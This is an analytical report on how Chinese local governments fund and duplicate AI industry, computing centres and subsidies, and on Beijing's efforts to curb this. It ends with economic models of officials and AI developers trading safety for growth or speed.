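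Computing capacity is easier to count, and it provides the closest evidence that such targets change what local governments do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), says that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digital targets and national performance indicators, often without regard to demand or to what the local power grid could supply. This is Schaefer's expert judgement, and it comes with no estimate of how many centres the targets produced. But a target for installed capacity would reward this behaviour, since a local government can meet it by installing machines that no developer wants to rent.

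## Why Chinese localities back the same industries

Chinese cities tend to support the same few industries at the same time. Their investment becomes duplicative when their combined spending exceeds what demand or local conditions justify. Each official may still have good reasons to join in, because a project that wastes money for the country can benefit a city and its mayor.

Localities often begin to back the same industry after Beijing signals that it matters. Officials who back it earn credit for compliance. If it disappoints, they share the failure with dozens of colleagues who made the same choice, whereas an official who chose a different industry would have to explain its failure alone.

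A city can also gain output and tax revenue from an industry that already has too many factories. Suppose national demand for a product is worth 100 billion yuan a year and ten cities share it equally. If an eleventh city builds a factory and wins an equal share, it gains about 9.1 billion yuan in sales, while each of the other ten loses about 0.9 billion. The eleventh city collects tax on the factory's sales and counts the factory in its growth figures. But unless the new factory is cheaper or better than the others, the country has paid for a factory that doesn't increase total sales.

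Local governments then bid for such factories. The business site Huxiu gives an example in its commentary *16万家企业“迁回”之后，地方政府拿什么抢项目？* (2026) ("After 160,000 Firms 'Moved Back', How Will Local Governments Compete for Projects?"). A factory costs 5 billion yuan, earns 700 million a year for ten years and is then worth 1 billion, which gives a return of about 8.6% a year. Local rewards worth 250 million yuan raise the return to about 9.6%. If the company requires a 9% return, the rewards lead it to build a factory it would otherwise have shelved. If 8.6% is enough, they only influence where it builds.

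An official who approves a project seldom bears the consequences if it fails. Banks lose on their loans, state firms and government funds lose on their shares, and the official's successor inherits the city's debts.

Local governments have subsidised industry more heavily since China's property market collapsed. As Ling Chen explains in *China's Economic Involution*, property had supplied about 40% of local revenue, and local governments turned to industry to replace the lost growth. The heaviest subsidies went to industries that the central government favoured, including AI, electric vehicles and wind power, and many places backed the same ones.

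### How closely cities follow their superiors

Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to analyze 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. They identified about 770,000 industrial policies and recorded which industries each one targeted. To limit invented answers, they had the models quote the passages they relied on, checked that those passages existed, and combined the answers of several models for the most important tasks.

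In an average year, a city targeted only about 7% of all industries. It was most likely to target an industry in the same year as its province did, and it followed the province more closely than the central government. That makes sense because provinces appoint city leaders. Before 2013, cities' choices had little detectable connection with the central government's after controlling for the province's. The connection became clear after 2013, when superiors also began to reward compliance more.

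Poorer cities followed their superiors' choice of industries more closely than richer ones. Cities also followed more closely when their leaders had no personal tie to the provincial Party secretary, such as a shared hometown, college or workplace. A tie to the governor, who ranks lower, made no difference. Cities moved closer to their superiors' choices in the year a new leader arrived, and leaders who came from another city backed some of that city's industries in the new one.

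Fang, Li and Lu also found that cities followed higher levels of government more closely in provinces with more cities, which they attribute to stronger political competition. An official with many rivals may see compliance as a way to show loyalty. But the number of cities is a doubtful measure of how hard officials compete, since each official in a Tullock contest tries less hard when there are more rivals. Officials in provinces with many cities may therefore follow orders because they have little hope of standing out in any other way.

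Cities were more likely to target industries in which they already specialised compared with the rest of their province, and richer cities were better at this. Even so, cities' choices grew more alike over time. Tax invoices from 2014 to 2018 show that cities whose choices most resembled their neighbours' also did a larger share of their trade within their own borders, which suggests that they protected local firms from competitors in other cities.

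Fang, Li and Lu offer three explanations for the growing similarity: cities obey the same directives, compete for the same key industries, and imitate cities that have succeeded. They leave separating these causes to later research.

Cities that imitated others by supporting an industry late attracted less new capital and smaller firms than the pioneers did, and firms there were less profitable and productive. Late adopters were also less likely to pick industries that suited them. They relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land, and less on supporting research or building up local suppliers. Latecomers also enter a more crowded market, which may explain part of the gap.

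When a city targeted an industry for support, the number of new firms rose by 13% and new capital by 32%, but productivity gains were short-lived. If AI follows the same pattern, local support will produce more AI companies without making them much better at building models.

### Whether rivals copy each other

Rivalry between officials discourages cities from copying one another, but only slightly. Luo and colleagues found that 82% of policies began locally and that officials are reluctant to copy their rivals, which at first seems to conflict with cities following their superiors and imitating one another. They counted two city leaders as close rivals if the leaders had similar ages, ranks, education and careers, since such people tend to compete for the same posts. When turnover made two cities' leaders more alike by one standard deviation, a city became 1.2% less likely to adopt a policy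 that the other had started. Across all policies, the same change made the two cities' policies only 0.2% less similar.

They argue that Beijing, for example, refused to adopt Shanghai's widely praised auctions of car licence plates because of political rivalry. They also found that local policies spread about 42% more slowly after the leader who started them left office, apparently because nobody else would get credit for promoting them.

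On average, a central policy reached about 16 cities within three years, while a local one reached fewer than four others. But the industries that cities adopted from central policies suited them 18 to 22% less well than the industries they chose for themselves. Luo and colleagues measured fit by whether a city already had the right suppliers and how much had been invested in the industry there during the previous decade. The gap was the same for policies that promised firms money, so cities were not merely copying central documents to look obedient.

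Wind power shows how this can happen. The industry first grew in China's north-west, where wind is strong and land is cheap. After 2013, central directives pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, where weak winds and a shortage of transmission lines produced "ghost wind farms".

Cities gain less from supporting industries that suit them poorly. When fit was measured by past investment, supporting an industry that suited a city better by one standard deviation led to about 29% more output and 19% more patent filings. When fit was measured by suppliers, the gains were about 8% and 9%. Luo and colleagues estimate that the shift towards central direction after 2013 worsened fit and so cost 580 billion yuan a year in industrial output. The shift also reduced the harm from rivalry, because officials could adopt a central policy without giving a competitor credit, but that gain was worth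 only 121 billion yuan a year.

This rough calculation leaves out other reasons for central direction. For example, Luo and colleagues found that the central government was more likely than local governments to promote industries that matter for national security. Beijing may well count AI among them and accept some waste to depend less on foreign technology.

### Competition or central direction?

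The two studies mostly measure different things. Luo and colleagues count a subsidy for making electric cars and a plan for charging stations as two policies, and their 82% figure covers every field of policy, including schools and waste collection. Fang, Li and Lu look at which industries a city supports. A city can follow Beijing in choosing AI and still invent its own way of supporting it. Fang, Li and Lu found that city governments were usually the first to try new tools, such as industrial funds, which higher levels of government then adopted.

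Their findings on political competition are also compatible. An official who wants to beat a rival has little reason to adopt the rival's idea, but good reason to adopt one from a superior. If all the rivals follow their superiors in this way, they end up supporting the same industry without copying each other.

The studies disagree about what causes duplication. Two findings by Luo and colleagues point to central direction. First, the closest rivals had slightly less similar policies than other cities, though their policies should have been especially similar if competition between officials were enough to make cities alike. Second, when the central government took up an industry that some cities already supported, the cities that joined afterwards were much less suited to it than the earlier ones.

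But cities can also crowd into an industry without being told to, because its market is attractive. In Fang, Li and Lu's data, local governments led the way on electric vehicles. Cities generally targeted industries that were already growing fast, while the central government tended to step in when growth was slowing. City governments also lost interest in solar power after falling prices ruined many producers, although the central government continued to promote it.

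Central direction probably has more influence than competition on cities' decisions to back AI, and less on how much they spend on it and how soon. If so, a ban on subsidies could reduce what cities spend bidding against each other, but most would still have an AI plan. To change that, Beijing would also have to stop rewarding every city for having one.

### The electric vehicle precedent

Such a build-up can lead to what Chinese commentators call involution (*neijuan*), competition so intense that it exhausts the competitors without a matching gain. They describe the electric vehicle industry as a case of it. Ling Chen describes a cycle in which the central government sets a growth target and local officials subsidise industry to meet it. More firms enter and prices fall. Lower profits and wages then weaken demand, so officials need still more investment to reach the target.

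Hundreds of electric vehicle makers were founded across China from the mid-2010s. About 400 have closed since 2018, and about 100 remain. The industry's profit margin fell from 7.8% in 2017 to 4.4% in 2025. Ling Chen cites an estimate that about 50 of the remaining makers were unprofitable and would have to cut back in 2026.

Chinese manufacturers used only 74% of their capacity in 2025, the lowest level in a decline that began in 2021. That figure is only a rough guide to how many car plants stood idle, because it covers every kind of factory, and even healthy industries leave some capacity unused.

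Local governments helped keep the contest going. Guangdong supported the carmaker Xpeng, Beijing supported Li Auto and Anhui supported NIO. Common forms of support included land, subsidies and loans. Suppliers bore part of the cost. BYD, the largest producer, paid them with notes that could take 270 days or more to turn into cash, and other carmakers copied the practice. Some producers also registered new cars as used, which reduced their stocks, raised their sales figures and let them claim subsidies meant for second-hand cars.

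Yet the industry has also been a commercial success. Its exports doubled in 2025, and Ling Chen judges that it is still growing very fast and, unlike property, has not set off a wider crisis. An AI boom could likewise cause heavy losses for investors and local governments but leave a few strong companies.

### When duplication works as an experiment

Those survivors are the best argument for duplication. Nobody could have known in 2015 which carmakers would succeed, so backing many gave China more chances to find a good one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

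The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. If all 30 cities back the same technology and it does not work, they all fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds stays close to 5% however much they spend. AI companies that try different ways of training models come closer to making independent attempts than cities that build similar data centers with the same kinds of chips.

China does learn from local trials. The central government later adopted nationally or ran its own trials of about a quarter of the local policies in Luo and colleagues' data, although it took nearly six years on average to get involved. But a trial is useful only if governments stop funding what fails. When a city keeps a weak company alive to protect jobs and its own investment, it hides the failure and leaves less money and fewer engineers for stronger companies.

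Central planners seem to want the benefits of variety without the waste. In August 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, promised more support for private companies so that more "dark horses" would emerge. Fortune took "dark horses" to mean start-ups like DeepSeek, whose cheap and powerful model had surprised people around the world that January.

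### Beijing's attempts to stop it

The central government has tightened its rules on local support for industry since 2024, when the State Council issued a regulation on fair competition review. Local governments at county level and above must now let market regulators check measures while they are drafting them. In the first half of 2026, regulators reviewed more than 30,000 measures and had over 6,600 changed, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. The reviews evidently have some effect, but more than one in five drafts still needed changes two years after the regulation was issued.

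In January 2025, the State Council's General Office issued rules on government venture capital funds. According to Huxiu's summary, counties face strict limits on starting new funds, and a government should not normally set up more than one fund for the same industry. The rules also discourage funds that duplicate one another or leave money idle. But the one-fund limit applies to each government separately, so ten cities can still each have an AI fund.

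In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that every province was proposing AI and computing projects. On 29 August, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC told reporters that China would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI, Fortune reported. Zhang said provinces should build on their own strengths, but the agency did not say which kinds of AI investment were excessive.

Officials therefore heard two messages at once. At the same briefing, the NDRC said it would keep issuing vouchers to help companies pay for computing power and would test subsidies for consumers who buy AI products, as Nurmamat reports in *China doubles down on AI*. Days earlier, the State Council had published the "AI Plus" plan, which set high adoption targets. A mayor could easily conclude that doing too little about AI was riskier than doing too much.

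The campaign became more specific in 2026. In March, Trivium China reported in *Beijing takes aim at local government subsidy wars* (2026) that the central government had warned local governments and the firms they support. The market regulator began a drive to enforce fair competition review in April, and a national campaign against involution followed in May. In July, the regulator announced spot checks targeting illegal local subsidies and the places with the most violations, according to the *Beijing News*.

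On 21 August, the finance ministry confirmed that it and other ministries had set up a national "negative list" of forbidden local subsidies, the business news outlet Yicai reported. Local governments may no longer tie rewards to a company's investment, output, revenue, profit or invoices, according to Huxiu. The ministries want to prevent all new violations, but will deal with existing ones by category.

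Some local governments have changed course. In June, a development zone in Hubei province repealed a year-old scheme meant to help projects start construction and production faster. Nationally, provinces and cities have scrapped or amended 833 documents and agreements that offered improper tax incentives, and nearly 160,000 companies have moved their registration back to where they operate. Many of these companies had registered elsewhere to collect a rebate but kept their operations where they were, so the competition for them had shifted tax revenue between places without adding to production.

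MLex's *Subsidy tactics persist despite Chinese govt's drive to curb excessive competition* (2026) reported at the end of April that other local governments were still using disguised subsidies to attract investment, despite repeated warnings. The finance ministry had not yet confirmed the negative list, so the report does not show whether the list works.

Competition may also shift to forms of help that the list still allows. Huxiu warns that if local funds chase the same companies, they may bid up share prices as they once bid up subsidies. Local governments can also offer cheap electricity. By Huxiu's estimate, cutting the price by 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save a large AI data centre about 74 million yuan a year. Over ten years, the savings would be nearly three times the 250 million yuan package in the factory example.

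Ling Chen argues that the campaign against involution has run into trouble because the central government still pursues targets for GDP and industrial growth. Beijing has begun to address officials' motives as well as their methods. The finance ministry's report on the first half of 2026 mentions a nationwide campaign to teach officials a "correct view of political achievement". Its effect on what mayors build will depend on whether provinces stop promoting the mayors who build the most.

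## How local money and computing centres affect the pace of Chinese AI

Chinese local governments mainly offer AI developers money and computing power. They invest through guidance funds, also called government venture capital funds. They also build computing centres and pay part of the bill when companies rent chips.

### Government money in AI companies

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the investments of 1,863 Chinese government funds, central and local, with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. A government agency usually runs each fund and can veto its investments. State firms and state banks supply part of the money, and the government's share comes from taxes and land sales.

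Local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Beraja and colleagues attribute this partly to competition between officials who each wanted a fund. A change in the law also contributed. From 2015 the central government restricted local subsidies and borrowing, but growth still counted towards officials' promotion. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) argues that local governments therefore turned to buying shares.

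About 73% of the money went into other funds before it reached a company. Beraja and colleagues followed it through up to four layers of ownership, until they had linked more than 90% of it to firms that make goods or provide services. AI firms received 23% of the total, and the paper puts their share at $184 billion, divided among 9,623 firms. (That is closer to 20% of $912 billion, perhaps because the funds had not yet invested all their capital or the researchers could not trace it.)

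An "AI firm" here is any company whose registration mentions a term such as AI, facial recognition, robotics, automation or big data. About 1.4 million Chinese companies qualify, so a large share of the $184 billion may have gone to makers of cameras and factory equipment. The data also end in 2023, when the current wave of Chinese language models had barely begun.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly. Poorer provinces tend to have a larger share of the country's government fund capital than of its AI firms. Beraja and colleagues see a benefit in this, because limits on internal migration make it hard for some entrepreneurs to move to where private investors are. But the leading AI cities also get a smaller share of government money than of private money.

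Government funds chose firms that looked weaker than those private investors chose. At the time of investment, the average firm with private backing had produced about three times as much software as the average firm with government backing. The government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023, although the privately backed firms still produced more in total. A low starting point makes fast percentage growth easier. For example, a firm that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many programs.

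Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, about 71% received government money first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat a government fund's choice as a signal that a firm will do well under future policy. Consistent with this explanation, private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in a firm directly rather than through another fund, especially if the firm had produced little software. But the order alone does not show that government money attracted private money, since private investors might have invested anyway once a firm was ready for them.

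### Whether the money caused the growth

Firms backed by a government fund from their own city looked no better at the start than firms backed by funds from elsewhere, but they had produced much more software by 2023. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a sign that local funds can spot promising firms. If so, many of these firms might have grown just as fast with money from other investors.

A city that owns part of a company has reasons to help it in other ways, such as buying its products, finding it an office or giving it access to public data. A comparison of funded and unfunded firms would mix the effects of this help with those of the investment. Software counts are also an imperfect measure, because a firm might split its work into more programs to impress a government shareholder. Beraja and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say more evidence is needed on whether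 the innovation justifies the cost.

Cheng, Xu and Yang come closer to showing cause and effect. The 2015 restrictions had a greater effect on cities that had relied more on subsidies. Each additional percentage point in a city's subsidy rate before the reform led to about 0.4% more government venture investment afterwards. The more affected cities then gained more patents and private venture capital. Fewer new firms opened there, but those that did had more capital.

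The reform probably caused the change, since it came from Beijing and these cities had followed similar trends to the others before it. But the study compares one kind of support with another, not with no support. Part of the improvement may also have come from ending subsidies that had kept weak firms alive. The study covers every industry, so it supports preferring venture funds to subsidies but doesn't show that either produces better AI models.

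Cheng and colleagues also found that government investors prefer more mature firms with larger registered capital, which seems to conflict with Beraja and colleagues' description of weaker firms. Both could be right, because a well-capitalised company can have very little software, and AI firms may differ from other firms.

### Five cities and one developer

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, develops large language models. Between March and July 2025, it raised money from state investors in five cities (Caixin, *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*, 2025).

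| 2025 | City | Funding round or investment |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hangzhou | over 1 billion yuan, with other investors |
| March | Zhuhai | 500 million yuan |
| March | Chengdu | – |
| April | Beijing | 200 million yuan |
| July | Shanghai | 1 billion yuan |

Without Chengdu's contribution, the rounds come to about 2.7 billion yuan. Zhipu spends heavily on research, and it lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of that year, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. At that rate, the money would have covered its losses for nearly seven months.

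Private investors backed Zhipu before these cities did, the reverse of the usual order in Beraja and colleagues' data. The technology companies Alibaba and Tencent already owned shares, and investors had valued Zhipu at about $3 billion in May 2024, according to The Standard's *Alibaba Backed Zhipu raises 1 billion yuan as DeepSeek heats up AI*.

Hangzhou invested in Zhipu soon after DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became famous. Reuters reported that Zhipu promised in return to focus on serving businesses in the surrounding province of Zhejiang and the Yangtze River Delta. A city can therefore gain some local business from a developer without persuading it to move its headquarters.

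In this case, competition between cities put more money into one established developer, when it might have produced five weak ones instead. Cities can pool capital this way because several can own shares in the same company.

It is less clear that Zhipu would have lacked funding without the cities' investment. The broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported that Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion (about 4 billion yuan) by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and that by June its shares had risen to more than ten times their initial price. Private investors might also have provided the money in 2025, though perhaps later or on worse terms. The cities most plausibly helped Zhipu keep up its spending in the months before the listing.

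### Computing centres and vouchers

An AI computing centre houses specialised chips, storage and fast connections, and its operator usually rents capacity to others. Its usefulness depends on whether the job is pretraining, fine-tuning or inference. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when thousands of chips work together on huge quantities of text. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a task such as answering bank customers. Inference is running the model for users.

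Pretraining a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) takes a cluster of at least 10,000 advanced chips, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* ("How AI Computing Infrastructure Supports Its Users"), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2025), a state research institute. It gives a centre of about 100 PFLOPS (0.1 EFLOPS) as enough to fine-tune models of around 10 billion parameters or to run inference. Most centres that local governments have built are useful mainly for these smaller jobs.

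Vouchers lower the price of using computing centres. Under the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's rules for 2026, companies operating in the city can claim back part of what they pay to rent AI chips from an unaffiliated provider. Separate vouchers help pay for data and for using other companies' models.

The amount of this help varies greatly between cities. *警惕算力招商内卷* ("Beware of Involution in Attracting Investment with Computing Power", *Outlook Weekly*, 2026) describes a southern city that gives a company up to 10 million yuan a year in vouchers for training, while a provincial capital in the north-east gives at most 1 million. Some of the largest cities in the Yangtze River Delta pay half the cost. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, according to Lian (2026). That would support only five companies at the southern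 city's limit.

Even a voucher for 10 million yuan covers little of the computing needed to train a frontier model. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* gives a price, after a steep fall, of 75,000 yuan a month to rent a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. If a company added 10 million yuan of its own to the voucher, it could rent about 22 of these servers, or 178 chips, for a year. By CAICT's figures, Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 16,000 such chips for 54 days, which is about 13 times as much chip time. Frontier models have since needed far more. The voucher could still make a large difference to a start-up that is fine-tuning an existing model.

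Officials told *Outlook Weekly* that they feared falling behind neighbouring cities, which kept raising their subsidies and building more capacity. One manufacturing city in the Yangtze River Delta had little local need for AI computing but copied its neighbours' vouchers, and could not find enough companies to take them. Another locality built a large centre, but local demand was less than a third of its capacity. These examples come from reporters rather than a survey, but they show rivalry directly influencing decisions about AI.

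The same report describes a software company from Jiangsu that set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered subsidies and found it a computing partner. This brought Shanghai a company but did not add to the national supply of chips or engineers.

The head of one local state firm that supplies computing said the government wanted cheap computing to attract companies, and private operators would not supply it at that price. The subsidies went to the users, so the state firm could barely cover its running costs, and not the falling value of its equipment. Central controls on new centres have not fully stopped local governments from adding capacity, because some have private companies lead the projects or have state firms buy the servers without formally building a centre.

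### How much computing power China has, and how much of it works

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026, nearly three times the 788 EFLOPS that CAICT reported for a year earlier. By the end of September, capacity was 2,592 EFLOPS and 52 facilities had more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026).

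These figures add up the rated speeds of chips but do not show whether the chips have enough memory, fast links between them and reliable software. A thousand chips spread across ten halls count the same as a thousand in one cluster. CAICT considers 40 to 50% of rated speed good performance for a cluster in training. Estimates also vary with what they include. The research firm IDC put China's capacity in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, Gu reported, while an official count for the same year came to 90.

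The industry ministry put the utilisation rate for computing facilities of all kinds, including ordinary data centres with no AI chips, at 71.4% in June 2026. Xinhua does not break the rate down by city or owner, or explain what counts as use. A notice from the Shanghai commission shows that a national survey in 2025 asked operators how full their racks were. If the ministry's rate relies on similar answers, machines that are installed but idle could count as used.

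Some centres could also be nearly empty even when average use is high. If nine-tenths of capacity ran at 78% and the remaining tenth at 12%, the average would still be 71.4%. CAICT says that use varies widely and that centres led by local governments and state firms in particular need to improve.

Reports of idle centres were common after the building boom of 2023 and 2024. Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, counts more than 500 projects announced in those years and cites Chinese media reports that up to 80% of new capacity was unused in some facilities. Many centres had been designed for training large models, but smaller companies were giving up pretraining and starting to adapt models such as DeepSeek's instead.

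Demand has since soared, with daily use of Chinese models rising from about 100 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Yet in June 2026, the rating agency Dagong Credit still described temporary shortages of computing power alongside long-term idle capacity. *Guiyang Daily* (2026) reported in July that regions had built their own facilities to different standards, leaving "islands" of computing power.

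Construction of computing centres has also spread to smaller places. *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) reports that Shatian, a town in Guangdong, plans to have a computing park worth 100 billion yuan on a barren island by 2030. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, has opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan centre. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, has invested more than 1 billion yuan from its guidance fund, mainly in power and computing projects (Zhang and Xu, 2026).

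Some small places have large computing centres. The first phase of the centre in Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, has a capacity of 15 EFLOPS, which would take about 20,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips if the figure uses the usual 16-bit measure. That is enough for serious pretraining. The centre in Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, has a hundredth of that capacity.

### Where frontier models come from

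Frontier developers are concentrated in far fewer cities than local funds or computing centres. The China Academy of Urban Planning and Design counted 169 landmark AI models worldwide from January 2025 to September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cities Use Local Strengths to Play Leading Role* (2026). American companies developed 94 and Chinese companies 60. Of the Chinese models, 27 came from Hangzhou and 24 from Beijing, together 85% of the total.

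This count suggests that a new fund or computing hall rarely makes a city a base for frontier AI developers. Engineers and established technology companies probably matter more, and both are hard for a local government to create quickly. Centres elsewhere may still be useful to frontier developers, since the count records only where a developer is based, and a company in Hangzhou can rent chips in Inner Mongolia.

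DeepSeek, which grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund, is the clearest case of success without a city as shareholder. According to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding*, Hangzhou's state capital had never invested in a large-model developer before it backed Zhipu in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. TMTPost also mentions earlier, unspecified city "support" for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have had tax relief or other help, but it reached the frontier without the city's venture capital.

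The supply of advanced chips has been the tightest limit on larger developers. The United States bans exports of the best chips to China and, with its allies, restricts exports of the machines for making them. *China Securities Journal* (2026) reported that Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on equipment and other long-term assets in 2025, less than it had planned, because it could not buy enough chips. Local subsidies can do little about this shortage, because if the number of chips is fixed, a voucher changes who rents them or raises the rent.

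Chinese chips have only partly eased the shortage. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024. Huawei's chips were slower, had less reliable software and were in short supply. Huawei has since linked hundreds of them into single systems to compensate for their lower speed, but Caixin's *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* (2026) notes that such systems are complex and expensive.

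Chinese developers have made considerable progress in using domestic chips in 2026. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* recounts that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and that the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Other developers have gone abroad. TechSpot reports that Chinese companies lease data centres full of Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia. These leases give them computing power that Chinese localities could not provide.

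Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones in August 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, cited in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). In 2025, American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did. BOFIT credits Chinese developers' work on efficiency for keeping the gap in models much smaller than the gap in spending, and local governments can do little to direct that work.

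Local officials' boasts can make China seem stronger in AI than it is. Officials in Zhejiang told local media that the Jiashan centre would process data faster than traditional American supercomputers. If foreign governments took such claims as evidence of national capability, they might rush to respond to a centre that few developers use. BOFIT, part of Finland's central bank, instead judged China by the performance of its models, its companies' investment and its access to chips.

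### Whether scattered chips slow frontier training

Chips spread across many small centres are harder to use for training one large model. In ordinary training, each chip calculates how the model should change, and the chips must combine their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, this means exchanging about 2 terabytes. That would take 40 seconds over a line carrying 400 gigabits a second, which is far too long to wait at every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it would take about three seconds.

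Engineers training a model across distant centres can connect them with several lines, compress the data or exchange results less often. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile achieved over 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model spread across centres. These trials show that distance need not prevent efficient training, but state telecom companies ran them on their own networks. Joining dozens of local centres with different chips, owners and software would be harder.

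The harm to frontier training also depends on which chips the localities buy. If 40 cities each bought 2,000 Ascend chips, they would take a fifth of the 400,000 that Huawei reportedly aimed to make in 2025. Together, those 80,000 chips would form a larger cluster than the one Meituan used. But if the cities bought weaker chips that no frontier developer wanted, they would waste money without slowing frontier training. Blablová and Rahman see the division of chips among dozens of developers as an obstacle to frontier training, but they don't make this claim about division among cities. Local buying probably slows frontier training a little while chips are scarce, but the size of the effect is unknown because there is no published figure for how many of the best chips are in local centres.

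The same centres can be useful for adoption. Inference needs less coordination between chips than training does, and many small customers can share one site. Lichuan's centre runs at over 80% of capacity, serving tourism, government services and satellite data. Hangzhou's AI computing centre has served more than 500 local companies and schools, according to CAICT. Some of these customers could have rented from a cloud company instead, so a local centre increases adoption only where it is cheaper, closer or better suited to them.

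The research institute that helped organise the 2026 World Computing Conference expects inference to make up 85% of China's AI computing by 2030. The central government is linking local centres so that they can serve distant customers, and had built more than 70 connections between computing hubs and key regions by September, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). A half-empty centre in a county with few AI companies could then process queries from users in Shanghai, even if nobody would choose it to train a frontier model.

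## What happens to safety when officials are rewarded for growth

Local governments can make AI less safe even if they do little to speed up the development of the best AI models. Officials have limited time and staff, and a superior who rewards growth gives them a reason to take both away from safety.

The standard account of this problem is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Most jobs involve several tasks, so a reward for one task also affects how much attention people give to the others. A school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores will get more test practice, and perhaps less teaching of whatever the tests leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure output well and its employees would respond strongly to a bonus.

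### An official with two tasks

Suppose that a mayor puts effort g into growth and effort s into safety, for example by inspecting mines. Each unit of growth effort gains the mayor b, mainly through a better chance of promotion. Each unit of safety effort gains m, which may come from superiors, from avoiding a scandal or from a clear conscience. The effort costs the mayor

½(g² + s² + 2kgs).

The number k, which is less than 1, measures how work on either task affects the difficulty of the other. If k is above zero, work on growth makes work on safety harder, perhaps because the mayor is busier or because safety rules slow production.

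The mayor adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it gains. For growth this means b = g + ks, and for safety m = s + kg. Solving the two equations together gives

g = (b − km)/(1 − k²) and s = (m − kb)/(1 − k²).

When k is above zero, a larger reward for growth lowers safety effort, even if the reward for safety stays the same. The table uses k = 0.5.

| Reward for growth (b) | Reward for safety (m) | Growth effort (g) | Safety effort (s) |
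|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Raising the reward for growth from 1 to 2 eliminates safety effort. Raising the reward for safety to 1.5 brings safety effort back to 0.67 but reduces growth effort.

The result depends on k. If k is zero, safety effort stays at 1 however much the mayor gains from growth. If safety helps growth, k is negative. For example, a chemical plant that explodes stops producing, so a mayor who wants output has a reason to prevent explosions. With k = −0.5 and m = 1, doubling the reward for growth from 1 to 2 raises safety effort from 2 to 2.67.

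Superiors usually have to judge safety from reports. Suppose the mayor can raise the reported safety score by f by hiding or reclassifying accidents, and that doing so lowers the mayor's payoff by ½f². If all of m depends on the report, the mayor falsifies until f = m. With b = 2 and m = 1, the mayor reports a safety score of 1, all of it false. Doubling m to 2 raises real safety effort from 0 to 1.33 and falsification from 1 to 2. A stronger reward for safety can therefore save lives while making the statistics less reliable.

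If superiors cannot observe safety at all, only conscience and the fear of scandal motivate officials to maintain it. Superiors can then protect safety only by weakening the reward for growth, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage can make sense.

### Developers who trade safety for speed

AI developers face a similar choice when they race one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds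 losing to a rival.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning this way is worth about s − D to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so it prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as D/e (up to the maximum of 1) and still win.

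For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses safety of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, safety falls to 0.25.

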